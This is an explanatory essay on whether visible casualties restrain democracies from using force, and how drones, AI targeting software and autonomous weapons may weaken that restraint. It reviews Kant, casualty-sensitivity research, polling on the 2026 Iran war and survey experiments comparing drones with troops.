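# Witnesses, visible casualties and democratic restraint on automated military force

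## The claim that visible deaths restrain democracies, and what automation changes

Democratic restraint on war is the idea that governments answerable to voters use force less readily because voters bear the consequences and can see them. The idea dates from the eighteenth century and drew new attention after 2001, when the United States began attacking people with armed drones whose pilots could sit thousands of miles away. If the restraint depends on soldiers being killed or wounded, weapons that put no soldier in danger may weaken it. If it depends on people at home learning about everyone a war kills, it also depends heavily on who sees each death and what happens to their report. Artificial intelligence complicates both possibilities because software now proposes targets faster than human analysts can, and some weapons can choose a target without a person.

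### Kant and the people who pay for a war

The classic version of this claim comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795, in Ian Johnston's 2012 translation), he argued that a republican constitution could lead to lasting peace because the subjects must consent before the state goes to war. They would think carefully, since they would have to do the fighting themselves, pay for it out of their own property, repair the damage, and then carry a debt that new wars would keep them from ever paying off. A monarch who owns the state loses none of his banquets, hunts or palaces when war comes, so he can start one for petty reasons.

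Kant used "republic" to mean representative government in which the power that makes the laws is separate from the power that carries them out. He distinguished this from democracy, which to him meant direct rule by all the people. Public feeling therefore restrains a ruler only to the extent that it influences a body whose consent the ruler needs. Kant also worried about arrangements that make war easy. He wanted to abolish standing armies, partly because he thought paying men to kill or be killed uses them as machines in the hands of the state. He wanted to forbid national debts for foreign conflicts because credit gave rulers an "easy way of engaging in war".

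Kant lists only burdens that fall on the citizens of the state deciding whether to go to war, and foreign deaths are not among them. A voter who considered only those burdens would have no reason to object to a war that killed many people abroad but burdened no one at home.

Scholars revived Kant's claim in the 1980s as the "democratic peace" thesis. According to a chapter in *Kant and Modern Philosophy*, they pointed out that democracies had not fought one another during the previous two centuries. This finding does not show how readily democracies attack dictatorships or armed groups, the kinds of opponents against which the United States has used its drones.

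### Drones as a moral hazard

*Do Drones Undermine Democracy?* (Singer, 2012) is the best-known modern statement of the argument. Peter W. Singer, a scholar of military robotics, began with the ties between Americans and their wars that had already disappeared. The country had no draft, and fewer than 0.5 percent of adults served on active duty. Congress had last declared war in 1942. During World War II, 85 million Americans bought war bonds, but nobody bought any in the decade before Singer wrote. The remaining tie was the death of soldiers and the letters of condolence that followed, and Singer argued that drones removed this too. The United States had carried out more than 300 drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 without a vote in Congress for or against them. When forces loyal to Muammar Gaddafi shot down an unmanned American Fire Scout helicopter in June 2011, during the air war in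 Libya, the story did not make the next day's newspapers.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, describe a similar pair of cases from Bosnia in 1995. When the American pilot Scott O'Grady was shot down, his six days evading capture became a major media event. The loss of a Predator drone that August attracted much less attention.

Singer supported most of the drone strikes but objected to how the country decides to use force. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), David Cortright similarly objected that having drones may weaken moral and political constraints on fighting at all, not that they keep soldiers safer.

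The moral hazard argument is that governments use force more readily when their own citizens bear less of the burden. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps, in The Stone's *The Moral Hazard of Drones* (2012), define a moral hazard as a situation in which people take greater risks because they can avoid the consequences. Economists took the term from insurance, where someone with full coverage may take less care because the insurer pays for the damage and cannot watch what the customer does. In war, the government and its voters are like the customer, and the people who live where the missiles land are like the insurer, except that they never agreed to take on the risk and are not paid for it.

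Moral hazard arises in insurance when the insurer bears the loss and cannot see what the insured person is doing. Most writing about drones concentrates on who bears the loss, but Kaag and Kreps also touch on who can see. Their essay starts from Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to murder a king. They worry that international media may overlook the "slow accretion of foreign casualties" when each strike kills only a few people. Insurers respond to moral hazard partly by monitoring their customers. In war, that monitoring falls to witnesses, reporters and legislators, who may or may not be able to do it.

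Political scientists also put the cost argument in terms of bargaining. In the simplest model, two states in a dispute have a range of settlements that both prefer to war, and the width of that range is the sum of their expected costs of fighting. Nuclear weapons widen the range by making war ruinous. Walsh and Schulzke argue that drones cut their owner's costs, which would narrow it. A narrower range makes agreement harder to reach but does not make war certain.

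Walsh and Schulzke observe that the moral hazard argument is largely speculative, carried over from other fields without evidence specific to drones. Their survey experiment found no moral hazard among American respondents. A president might still be subject to moral hazard even if voters are not.

### Party, victory and secrecy

Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, has argued that American support for wars mostly follows partisan and group conflict at home. People who follow politics tend to back a war when leaders of both parties do, and to side with their own party when leaders split. Opinion on the Iran war, which the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, fits this pattern. In a March survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 88 percent of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents said the United States had made the wrong decision in striking Iran, while 71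 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners said it had made the right one, though the war and its casualties were the same for both groups. In *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force*, Maxey (2025) argues that such polarization weakens accountability, because even majority opposition does a president little political harm if it includes nobody from the president's own party.

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue instead that voters will tolerate casualties as long as they expect to win. In eight waves of surveys, fewer than 5 percent of respondents said they measured progress by the number of US casualties, which counts against the objection that people simply see a war with few American dead as a success. Berinsky and James Druckman raise the harder objection that people may expect to win a war because they already support it.

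A government can also escape judgment by hiding what it does. James Joyner, in Outside the Beltway's *Drone Strike on Democracy*, considered secrecy the most serious problem with the drone campaign. Intelligence and special-operations units ran it covertly, and almost nobody who knew the details could share them, so nobody else could judge whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. If he is right, the use of drones matters little to the problem, since a commando raid or a proxy army can be just as secret. In practice, though, protecting soldiers and keeping operations secret are hard to separate. Maxey writes that the Obama administration relied more on armed drones both to avoid military casualties and to carry out counterterrorism "below the public's radar". A dead or captured soldier is one of the things most likely to expose a secret operation, so a weapon that puts no soldier at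 risk also makes the operation easier to keep secret.

### Three costs and the people who see them

The toll of a war includes own-side casualties, meaning soldiers of the country using force who are killed or wounded; civilian harm, meaning deaths and injuries of civilians and damage to what they depend on; and financial costs. Each can change without the others. By late July 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *One in three American back US, Iran war*, 18 American soldiers had died in the Iran war, thousands of people had died in Iran and Lebanon, and gasoline had risen from about $3 a gallon to just over $4. Scripps News' *Iran war's cost to American taxpayers grows to an estimated $47.1 billion* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave Congress that estimate in October. It was more than 25 percent above the July estimate, according to Stewart (2026), in *US costs of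 Iran war rise to over $47 billion*. These reports give an exact count of American deaths and an estimate of spending to the nearest hundred million dollars, but only "thousands" for deaths in Iran and Lebanon, with fighters and civilians counted together.

Different effects of a war are visible to different people. Drivers see gasoline prices for themselves. The armed forces name their own dead, and hometown newspapers print the names. The public usually learns of civilian harm abroad only if the press or an investigating organization finds it. A legislature can demand information that reporters cannot, such as a spending estimate or a classified briefing, but its members may not be free to repeat what they hear.

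The Iran war was unpopular even though so few Americans died. *Just 1 in 4 Americans Supports US Strikes on Iran* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken as the war began, in which 27 percent of Americans approved of the strikes and 43 percent disapproved. Approval was still below 40 percent in July. By comparison, about 70 percent supported the Iraq war in its early months, and about 90 percent supported the war in Afghanistan. This does not refute the moral hazard argument, because nobody knows how the Iran war would have polled if several hundred Americans had died. There are hints that support would have been lower. In an AP-NORC poll described in PBS's *Poll shows most Americans feel war against Iran has gone too far*, about 6 in 10 Americans opposed sending ground troops to Iran, while just under half opposed airstrikes. Casualty aversion, the tendency of support to fall as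 actual or expected casualties rise, could explain that gap, but so could a belief that ground wars drag on.

Disapproval did not stop the war either. By early October, 65 percent of Americans disapproved of President Trump's handling of it, according to *Iran Conflict Remains Deeply Unpopular* (Hartig, 2026). The clearest political consequence came in the November 3 midterm elections. Trump and Vice President Vance have both acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican defeats, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

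### Three kinds of automation

A remote strike is an attack by a drone or long-range missile whose operators are not at the place attacked. Singer, Kaag and Kreps had this kind of automation in mind, and it removes soldiers from danger. Walsh and Schulzke note that an enemy could shoot down the entire American drone force without killing anyone. Remote strikes continue an old trend, as artillery crews were already safer than mortar crews because they fired from farther away.

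An AI decision-support system is software that sorts data and proposes targets or weapons for a person to approve. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven identifies potential targets by analyzing data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports, and that it supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Such software takes nobody out of danger by itself, so if a crewed bomber flies the mission, the crew runs the same risk as before.

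Automation changes the pace of strikes. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month, or one every three or four minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted in the same article, thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Investigators who need days to establish what happened at one site cannot keep up with hundreds of new sites a day, and thousands of strikes may have taken place before a legislature holds a debate.

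An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It adds almost no safety for the attacker's forces when it replaces a drone flown from another continent, because the pilot was already safe, but it may add a great deal when it replaces infantry or drone operators near the front. In either case, no person approves the particular attack, so someone investigating why the weapon struck a particular house has no human decision about that target to examine.

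Automation can therefore weaken democratic restraint in two ways. It can prevent deaths that voters at home would certainly have heard about, and it can make the remaining deaths, mostly foreign ones, harder to trace. The moral hazard argument is mainly about the first effect, but a government could make deaths much harder to trace without making any soldiers safer.

### From a death to a political consequence

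Five things have to happen before a death in a military strike has a political effect. Somebody has to witness the death, or at least find the body, and record it with a place, a date and if possible a name. Somebody also has to establish which armed force caused it and make it public. Finally, voters, officials or legislators have to act on it.

A soldier's death normally gets through the first four steps almost automatically, because the soldier's own armed forces know who died and tell the family. A foreign civilian's death can fail at any of them. In June 2004 an American drone strike in South Waziristan, Pakistan, killed the Taliban leader Nek Mohammed, two young boys and several others. People in the area knew about the deaths, but Pakistan's government at first claimed the attack as its own. Anyone who believed that claim had no reason to hold the United States responsible. Party loyalty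 and hopes of victory mainly affect the fifth step, when people decide what to do about a death they already know of, while secrecy affects the earlier steps.

An invented example shows how losses build up. Suppose that strikes kill 100 civilians, and that each death has the same chance of getting through each of the first four steps. Multiplying the chances gives the number left after each step, rounded here to whole deaths:

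| Deaths remaining once someone has… | 90% chance per step | 80% chance per step | 70% chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| witnessed them | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| recorded them | 81 | 64 | 49 |
| attributed them | 73 | 51 | 34 |
| made them public | 66 | 41 | 24 |

At 90 percent per step, the public can learn of about two-thirds of the deaths. At 80 percent, it can learn of only 41 in 100, although no single step looks especially bad. Perfect attribution would raise that figure only to 51 if the other three steps stayed at 80 percent. Automation may also change the number of deaths. More precise weapons could kill fewer than 100 people in the same campaign, and faster targeting could lead to more campaigning.

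In practice the steps are not independent, although the multiplication above treats them as if they were. A city with hospitals, phone cameras and working journalists makes a death easier to witness, record, attribute and publicize, while a remote valley under a communications blackout makes all four harder. Suppose that 50 of the 100 deaths happen in such a city, where every death becomes public, and 50 in the valley, where the chance at each step is 60 percent. The average chance at each step is still 80 percent, but about 56 deaths become public instead of 41, and only 6 of the 56 are from the valley. The steps can also affect one another. A published report can prompt witnesses whom nobody had interviewed to come forward, and an army's admission that it carried out one strike can establish who was responsible for other deaths nearby.

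## How soldiers' deaths affect public support for a war

The deaths of a country's own soldiers usually become public, so their political effect depends mostly on how voters respond to them. Political scientists have studied this since the Vietnam War and still disagree. Althaus (2014), in *Uplifting Manhood*, sorts their answers into three groups: casualties lower support directly, they lower it only under some conditions, or they have no effect of their own. If the third answer is right, weapons that spare soldiers do not remove a restraint on war.

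### Mueller's curve

The classic study is the political scientist John Mueller's *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam* (1971). Throughout both wars, pollsters asked Americans whether entering the fighting was a mistake, and Mueller counted "no" as support. He compared the answers with the number of Americans killed, wounded or missing by the date of each poll. Support started high in both wars and fell with the logarithm of casualties. In his 1973 book, Mueller put the drop at about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold (passage reproduced in Miller, *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"*, 2007).

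The formula is

S = a − b × log₁₀(C)

where S is the percentage supporting the war, C is the number of casualties so far, and b is the number of points lost for each tenfold rise. When Mueller restricted the Korean data to questions almost identical to the Vietnam ones, he got a = 117.44 and b = 15.51. Those values give the following figures:

| Casualties so far | Predicted support | Points lost with the next 100 casualties |
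|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71% | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 40% | 0.007 |

Each additional casualty lowers support by about b/(2.3 × C) points, where C is total casualties so far and b is the drop in support for each tenfold increase in that total. The effect of each loss therefore shrinks as the total grows. A hundred casualties early in the war reduce support as much as a thousand do later, when the total is ten times larger. Support falls by about 4.7 points each time total casualties double, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 50,000 to 100,000. In a later article quoted by Econlib, Mueller explained that reluctant supporters leave quickly, leaving a harder core.

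If the curve is right, weapons that keep a war's casualties to 1,000 instead of 10,000 would leave public support for the war about 15 points higher. However, the formula cannot be used for a war without losses, because below about 13 casualties it predicts support above 100 percent.

The main weakness of the model is that a running total can only go up. If support is lower at the end of a war than at the start, it will correlate with the casualty total, but also with the length of the war, the money spent and anything else that accumulates. Sidman and Norpoth (2012), in *Fighting to win*, retested the model with this in mind. They added polls to fill some of the gaps in Mueller's series, and used a statistical technique that allows for missing months and for the resemblance between support in one month and the month before. They also counted only soldiers killed in action.

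For Korea, a simple regression gave a drop in support of 20.5 points for each tenfold rise in deaths. When Sidman and Norpoth allowed for the resemblance between neighboring months and for China's entry into the war in late 1950, the estimate became a rise of 1.6 points. For Vietnam, a similar correction, with a control for the Tet Offensive, the large Communist attack of January 1968, shrank the drop from 9.6 points to 3.6. Support in November 1967, after three years of mounting deaths, was exactly the same as in November 1964. Sidman and Norpoth attribute a fall of about 22 points to the Chinese intervention and an eventual fall of about 14 to Tet, whereas Mueller had described the trends as "fairly impervious to particular events".

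The retest weakens Mueller's model but does not show that casualties had no effect. The Korean estimate has a standard error of 14.5 points, so a true drop of 15 points would also be compatible with the data. The controls are also a problem, because the Chinese intervention and Tet both killed many Americans in a short time. Controlling for them as separate events attributes any support lost because of those deaths to the events instead of to casualties. The Vietnam estimate is much more precise and rules out a drop near 15 points, if one accepts the control for Tet.

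The Iraq war poses a different problem for Mueller's model. Mueller himself pointed out that by early 2005, after about 1,500 combat deaths, over half of Americans called that war a mistake. About the same share had said so of Vietnam at the time of Tet, when nearly 20,000 soldiers had died. If support fell along the same curve in both wars, by 15 points with each tenfold increase in deaths, Iraq should have been about 17 points more popular than Vietnam at those two moments. The model can fit both wars if each has its own starting level or slope, but then it cannot predict how the public will respond to losses in a new war.

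### Recent and nearby deaths

In *War, casualties, and public opinion*, Scott Sigmund Gartner and Gary Segura argue that recent losses, which they call marginal casualties, affect opinion in addition to the total. Suppose two wars have each caused 10,000 casualties, one at a steady rate over four years and the other mostly in the past month. Mueller's formula gives the same support for both because their totals are equal. Marginal casualties can fall as well as rise, so Gartner and Segura's measure allows for opinion to recover during a lull. It also fits the timing of actual losses, which came early in Korea and climbed slowly until 1969 in Vietnam.

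Sidman and Norpoth reply that recent losses also follow long trends. Monthly deaths in Vietnam rose for years and then fell for years, and a series that changes so slowly can match changes in public opinion by coincidence.

Comparing places avoids much of this problem. On the same day, people in Ohio and Oregon have the same president, the same national death toll and much the same war news, but one state may have just buried several soldiers and the other none. If opinion in the two states diverges, the passage of time cannot be the reason. Gartner and colleagues found that support for the Vietnam War fell more in areas that had suffered heavy losses. In Iraq War polls from 2003 to 2006, people became more likely to favor withdrawal after recent deaths of soldiers from their own state, whatever the national total. The effect of local deaths was stronger than that of distant ones, but it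 faded quickly.

The local effect fades, so it cannot by itself explain a decline lasting years unless new deaths keep renewing it. It shows that some people react to the deaths themselves, and it suggests that the reaction depends on hearing about them. A local newspaper reports the soldier's name, school and funeral, while the national total is just one of many figures in the news. Segura and Gartner later extended their argument to wars of the last hundred years in *Costly Calculations*, which draws on tens of thousands of people's responses to real and hypothetical conflicts.

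### The prospect of winning

Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler asked Americans during the Iraq war whether attacking Iraq had been right, whether the United States would succeed, and how many deaths they would tolerate. People tolerated more deaths if they thought the attack was right, and especially if they expected success. The researchers also examined American deaths in three periods: the invasion, the occupation until the handover of sovereignty in June 2004, and the months after the handover. Deaths were associated with falling approval of President Bush only in the second period, when the war seemed to be drifting.

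A critic in the published exchange *Casualties and Polls* called this division artificial. Researchers who already know how opinion moved can choose dates that fit the pattern, and three periods in one war provide little evidence to test it. Richard Eichenberg's *Victory Has Many Friends* (2005) finds a similar pattern across more interventions. Before a conflict, fewer people support force when the question mentions casualties. Once the conflict is under way, support rises if the intervention succeeds, whatever the losses, and falls if it fails.

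Sidman and Norpoth found a similar pattern in a Gallup poll from February 1968, just after the Tet Offensive began. Seven in ten of those who thought the United States was making progress in Vietnam supported the war, compared with two in ten of those who thought it was losing ground. In November 1967 most Americans thought the United States was making progress, but by June 1968 more thought it was losing ground than gaining it.

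Berinsky and Druckman's objection applies here too, because a single poll cannot show whether people expected success before they supported the war or only afterwards. The Korean evidence is even more indirect. No suitable poll asked about victory, so Sidman and Norpoth used a 1951 question about whether President Truman or General Douglas MacArthur was right about how to fight the war. MacArthur wanted to widen the war and win it, while Truman was willing to settle for a stalemate. Seventy percent of those who sided with Truman backed the war, compared with 45 percent of those who sided with MacArthur. Siding with MacArthur could equally reflect lost hope of victory or dislike of Truman.

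### Following party leaders

These accounts all assume that people have at least a rough idea of a war's casualties. Berinsky doubts that they do. Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime* describes how he tested the conventional view against data from World War II and the Iraq war and concluded that it was wrong. During the Iraq war he asked people how many American soldiers had died. Their guesses varied wildly, and the accuracy of their guesses was almost unrelated to their opinion of the war. He then ran an experiment in which he told a random subset of respondents the correct number after they had guessed. Those respondents, even the ones who had guessed far too low, judged the war much as the others did.

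Berinsky argues that people take their position on a war from party leaders. If so, they interpret the casualty total to fit a view they already hold.

The experiment is good evidence that reading one number does not change many minds, but a correction in a survey gives people little information. By that point in the war, respondents might have seen a year of coffins, roadside bombs and grieving parents on television, and formed a fair impression of the losses without knowing the figure. The public as a whole was also fairly well informed, since individual estimates can be far off while their errors cancel out. In a February 2007 poll of 1,002 American adults, the median estimate was 2,974 American deaths, when the true number was about 3,100.

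Party leaders may also react to casualties. A senator who turns against a war after funerals in the home state can lead voters who never heard about those deaths to oppose it too. These voters would appear to follow their party, as Berinsky says, even though casualties had started the change. His experiment holds leaders' positions fixed, so it cannot detect this indirect effect.

### Unequal losses

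Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen found that poorer and less educated American communities have borne a disproportionate share of recent war deaths, a disparity they call the casualty gap. According to the University of Minnesota, these communities also have the least influence in Washington. This weakens the restraint that Kant described, because the people most exposed to a war have the least power to stop it.

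Their experiments tested whether Americans care about the casualty gap once they know about it. Boston University describes one that concerned a hypothetical war with Iran. Interviewers told people by telephone how many casualties the United States had suffered in each of its recent wars and asked how many would be acceptable in the new one. The average answer was 28,206. Among people who had also heard about the casualty gap, it was 16,923, or 40 percent lower. *Reassessing American Casualty Sensitivity* reports two further experiments in which learning about unequal sacrifice in earlier wars also affected how people weighed casualties.

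The difference between the groups is more trustworthy than the numbers. Everyone had just heard the tolls of earlier wars, including Vietnam, which may have led them to answer in the tens of thousands, and a few very large answers can pull up an average. An acceptable toll of 28,000 also does not mean that people would support the war until casualties reached that number. The finding does suggest that a war with few casualties can still provoke resentment if the public learns that they all come from the same kinds of places.

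### Where the theories part

These theories all predict that support will fall for much of a long and unsuccessful war, so Korea, Vietnam and Iraq have not settled which is correct. The theories' predictions differ more in the situations below.

| Theory | A costly battle that makes victory look likely | A quiet month after years of losses | Party leaders split while losses stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|
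| Total casualties (Mueller) | Support falls, though little if the total is already high | No change | No change |
| Recent casualties (Gartner and Segura) | Support falls | Support steadies or recovers | No change |
| Expected success (Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler) | Support holds or rises | Depends on whether the quiet looks like progress | Little change unless the split alters expectations |
| Party cues (Berinsky) | No change if leaders still agree | No change | Followers of the two parties move apart |

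World War II is evidence against any simple theory that public support for a war falls as casualties rise. It killed far more Americans than the Korean and Vietnam wars did, yet in an early 1944 Gallup poll only 14 percent expected to regard entering it as a mistake. The war does little to show whether support depends on expecting to win or on agreement among party leaders, because both conditions held. People expected to win, with more than 95 percent of those polled by late 1943 saying the Allies were winning, and party leaders broadly agreed about the war.

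Evidence from the Korean War helps to tell these theories apart. Democrats sided with MacArthur over Truman, a president from their own party, by a margin of 5 to 4. The party-cue theory also predicts that when leaders disagree in public, people who know more about foreign policy will be more divided by party, but Sidman and Norpoth found no significant difference. This is only one survey, though, and party cues may well matter more today because American parties are much more polarized than they were in 1951.

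The best evidence on whether deaths affect public support comes from Afghanistan. *Losing on the Home Front* examined casualties in the international force there and found that battlefield losses increased news coverage of the conflict and public demand for withdrawal. Similar losses had a significantly weaker effect on opinion when they happened around the time of major sporting matches, which crowded the war out of the news. The matches didn't affect who was winning the war or what party leaders thought of it, so the difference must come from how much people heard about the losses. A survey experiment reproduced the main results.

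Berinsky's argument is still partly defensible. News about a dead soldier often includes a politician's criticism of the war, so the matches may have kept both the death and the criticism out of the news. But his strongest conclusion, that casualties themselves make little difference, is hard to maintain for Afghanistan. Casualties there seem to affect support through publicity, which would also explain why local deaths have a larger effect and why telling people the correct number of deaths has so little. The size of the effect in any particular war remains uncertain, and Mueller's estimate of 15 points is probably too high as a general rule.

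### Opinion on the Iran war of 2026

The reported American death toll in the Iran war was only 18 in late July, although critics dispute whether official figures cover all losses. Yet support for the war was already unusually low in the first polls. The New York Times' *Unlike Past U.S. Conflicts, Iran Attack Is Opposed by Most Americans* reports that the lowest figure for support, from Reuters/Ipsos, was 27 percent and the highest, from Fox News, was 50 percent, compared with 97 percent after Pearl Harbor. In Change Research's *Voters Question U.S. Military Action in Iran*, 41 percent of voters supported the decision to attack and 54 percent opposed it.

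These polls come close to measuring opinion before any American had died, but they can't establish whether opposition came before the deaths. Change Research was still interviewing after the strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and after oil prices had risen more than 40 percent. Some respondents could have heard about American deaths, and some had probably noticed the price of oil. Marist Poll's *War with Iran, March 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,591 adults a few days later, from March 2 to 4. Of these, 56 percent opposed military action and 44 percent supported it, according to PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds*.

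Toufanian and Harty (2026), in *Americans Oppose an "Expensive," "Unnecessary," and "Dangerous" War with Iran*, found that 40 percent supported the war and 50 percent opposed it in April, roughly the same as in March. YouGov's *MAGA Republicans still support Iran war* (2026), which asked in April and July whether going to war had been the right decision, shows a slower decline. The last column of the table is the percentage in favor minus the percentage against.

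| Poll | When | For | Against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | As the war began | 27% | 43% | −16 |
| Change Research (voters) | As the war began | 41% | 54% | −13 |
| Marist Poll | March 2–4 | 44% | 56% | −12 |
| Toufanian and Harty | April | 40% | 50% | −10 |
| YouGov | April | 30% | 51% | −21 |
| YouGov | July 10–13 | – | – | −30 |

The polls used different questions, so only the two YouGov figures can be compared directly over time. Results also depend heavily on how each poll treats undecided people. The Marist figures leave nobody undecided, while 30 percent of the Reuters/Ipsos sample neither approved nor disapproved. This may partly explain why one in three Americans supported the war in a later Reuters/Ipsos poll in July, slightly more than at the start, even though the death toll had grown and gasoline cost a third more.

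Most of the opposition was therefore present within days. Under Mueller's curve for Korea, support would be about 98 percent after 18 casualties and 71 percent after 1,000, so by his model, actual losses cannot explain why support started so low. Expected losses might explain it, because people who foresaw a long war could have taken future deaths into account from the first day. In late March, Pew Research Center found that 54 percent of Americans expected the fighting to last at least six more months. But surveys that asked only about support cannot show whether people opposed the war because they feared casualties or because they thought it was unnecessary.

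Opinion split by party from the start. Change Research found that 85 percent of Republican voters favored the attack and 92 percent of Democrats opposed it. Views were more mixed among independents. Pew Research Center (2026) found that independents who lean Republican were divided, as 52 percent approved of Trump's handling of the conflict and 45 percent disapproved. In the Marist poll, about six in ten independents opposed military action.

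The later decline was similar across parties. Between April and July, YouGov's balance of opinion fell by 10 points among Republicans, 10 among independents and 7 among Democrats, who had little room left to fall. If party cues alone drove opinion, Republicans would be expected to hold steady as long as their leaders did. Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement nearly did, slipping from +75 to +72, but other Republicans went from narrowly favoring the decision to opposing it by 51 percent to 31. However, some Republicans who turned against the war might also have stopped identifying as MAGA, which would make the remaining group look loyal.

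The rise in gasoline prices is a plausible cause of the decline. Associated Press' *Polls show what Americans think about the war in Iran* (2026) reported in March that economic turmoil could hurt Trump politically and that many Americans worried the war was making the country less safe. The Americans surveyed by Toufanian and Harty did not want to spend billions more on the war, especially at the expense of health care. But prices, deaths and the length of the war all increased together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Mueller's critics found the same problem in his data.

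Disappointment with the results could explain the low support just as well. MEAWW's *Trump's Iran war faces broad public backlash as economic pressures mount* describes a Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans called the war a mistake as it entered its third month. Al Jazeera's *Poll finds 61 percent of Americans believe attacking Iran was a mistake* adds that only 19 percent thought the military action had succeeded, while 39 percent thought it had failed and 41 percent said it was too soon to tell. The war was then as unpopular as the Iraq war was in 2006, with only a small fraction as many American deaths. By July, according to Defense News' *Just one in three Americans backs Iran war*, most people were unsure what Trump's goals were, which makes it hard for them to expect success.

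Comparing states could separate these causes better than more national polls could. Gasoline prices differ between states, so researchers could check whether support fell most where prices rose most. A similar test for casualties would be much weaker, because there were only 18 deaths and most states had none.

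## Whether support for force rises when no soldiers are at risk

Polls taken during a war cannot easily separate the effect of casualties from the effects of other changes. A survey experiment can describe the same operation to everyone and change only the weapon. If people back the operation more strongly when no soldiers are at risk, that is evidence for one part of the moral hazard argument, that voters would let a government use force more often with drones than with troops.

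### Drones, piloted aircraft and ground troops

Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a mock news story in which al Qaeda had set up training camps in Yemen and had recently tried to bomb an American airliner. Some readers read that the United States planned to attack the camps with drone missiles, which would put no American personnel at risk. Others read that airplanes would drop bombs and that the militants probably had no weapons that could reach the planes. The rest read that paratroopers would attack. Everyone then rated whether to carry out the attack on a seven-point scale from definitely not to definitely. Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment twice, about a month apart. One sample was 1,000 adults whom the polling firm YouGov had selected to represent the American population, and the other was 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

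Support did not differ significantly between drones and piloted aircraft in either sample, but it was lower for ground troops. After adjusting for traits such as party and age, Walsh and Schulzke estimated that the odds of strong support were 0.72 times as high for paratroopers as for drones in the YouGov sample, and about 0.64 times as high in the other. The difference in percentages is smaller than these ratios may suggest. If half of the people who read about drones had given the top rating, a ratio of 0.72 would mean that about 42 percent of those who read about paratroopers did the same. Without the adjustments, the YouGov ratio was 0.79, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

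Large shares of all three groups supported the attack. Terrorists inspired by Islamic State had struck the United States, Belgium and France during the previous year, and the public might have worried more about the soldiers if it had been less frightened.

People who read about ground troops expected more casualties on their own side than the other participants did, but about the same chance of success and risk to civilians. This suggests that drones are more popular because they are safer for soldiers, not because people think they work better. But the drone group's story stated that no Americans would be at risk, so their answers about casualties may only reflect what they had read.

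In an experiment by Walsh and Schulzke, respondents judged pairs of attack plans that differed in several ways, including the weapon, the target, the goal, the chance of success and the likely harm to civilians. Ground troops were less popular than drones, while piloted aircraft were about as popular as drones. A high risk of civilian casualties reduced support more than switching from drones to troops did. Republicans rated the plans at 4.7 out of 7 on average and Democrats at 3.9, but both preferred drones to troops, so party loyalty does not explain the preference.

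The similar results for drones and piloted aircraft count against the claim that drones have changed the politics of war. Enemies have shot down few American pilots in recent decades, and the public seems to regard all air attacks as fairly safe for American forces. If safety makes force more acceptable, much of the increase in acceptance probably came with American control of the air, before armed drones existed.

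In an earlier experiment, Walsh showed 1,248 American volunteers different versions of an attack on camps in Yemen. Support was lower for a raid that would cause about 25 American casualties than for a drone strike that would cause none. The two versions also differed in the weapon used, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of casualties.

### Whether people stop caring about alternatives

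A voter can reasonably be readier to back a mission that is likely to kill fewer soldiers, so preferring drones is not in itself a moral hazard. The worry is that people will stop asking whether the attack is needed at all. Walsh and Schulzke tested this in a separate experiment, again on Mechanical Turk.

In this story, American forces planned to use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops to help Iraqi troops defend an important bridge against militants. Half of the respondents read that the secretary of defense had found the decision easy because the alternatives were unlikely to work, and the other half read that it had been difficult because the alternatives were likely to work. If drones create a moral hazard, good alternatives should reduce support for sending troops but make little difference to support for a drone strike.

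The table shows how having good alternatives affected support. A negative coefficient means they reduced support, and the last column converts each coefficient into an odds ratio like those above.

| Attack by | Respondents | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 381 | −0.67 (0.20) | 0.51 |
| Piloted aircraft | 387 | −0.46 (0.19) | 0.63 |
| Ground troops | 379 | −0.79 (0.20) | 0.45 |

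Good alternatives roughly halved the odds of stronger support for a drone strike, nearly as large an effect as for ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones do not make the public more willing to launch unnecessary attacks. The result is strong evidence against the extreme version of the argument, that people stop caring about alternatives once their own soldiers are safe.

This is much weaker evidence against a moderate version of the moral hazard argument. The difference between the coefficients for drones and ground troops is about 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.28. The data are therefore consistent with drones halving people's interest in alternatives or not reducing it at all. However, the smallest effect was for piloted aircraft, whereas under the moral hazard argument it should have been for drones.

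The story's alternatives to a drone strike were dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops or flying more Iraqi troops to the bridge, so somebody would still have had to fight for it. People who chose these options may have wanted Iraqis to do the fighting. The experiment shows that Americans will pass up a drone strike if a local ally can fight instead, but it does not show that they would pass one up to give negotiations more time.

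### What a weapon tells people about a war

In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) raised a more basic objection to the earlier work, which Walsh had co-written. It applies to any comparison between drones and troops. Governments choose weapons to suit the conflict, and they may choose drones where ground forces would be in unusual danger. Readers can therefore also infer what kind of conflict it is from the weapon in a news story. Those who read about paratroopers may imagine a bigger war, with more at stake and no quick way out, while those who read about a drone may imagine a single strike on a remote camp.

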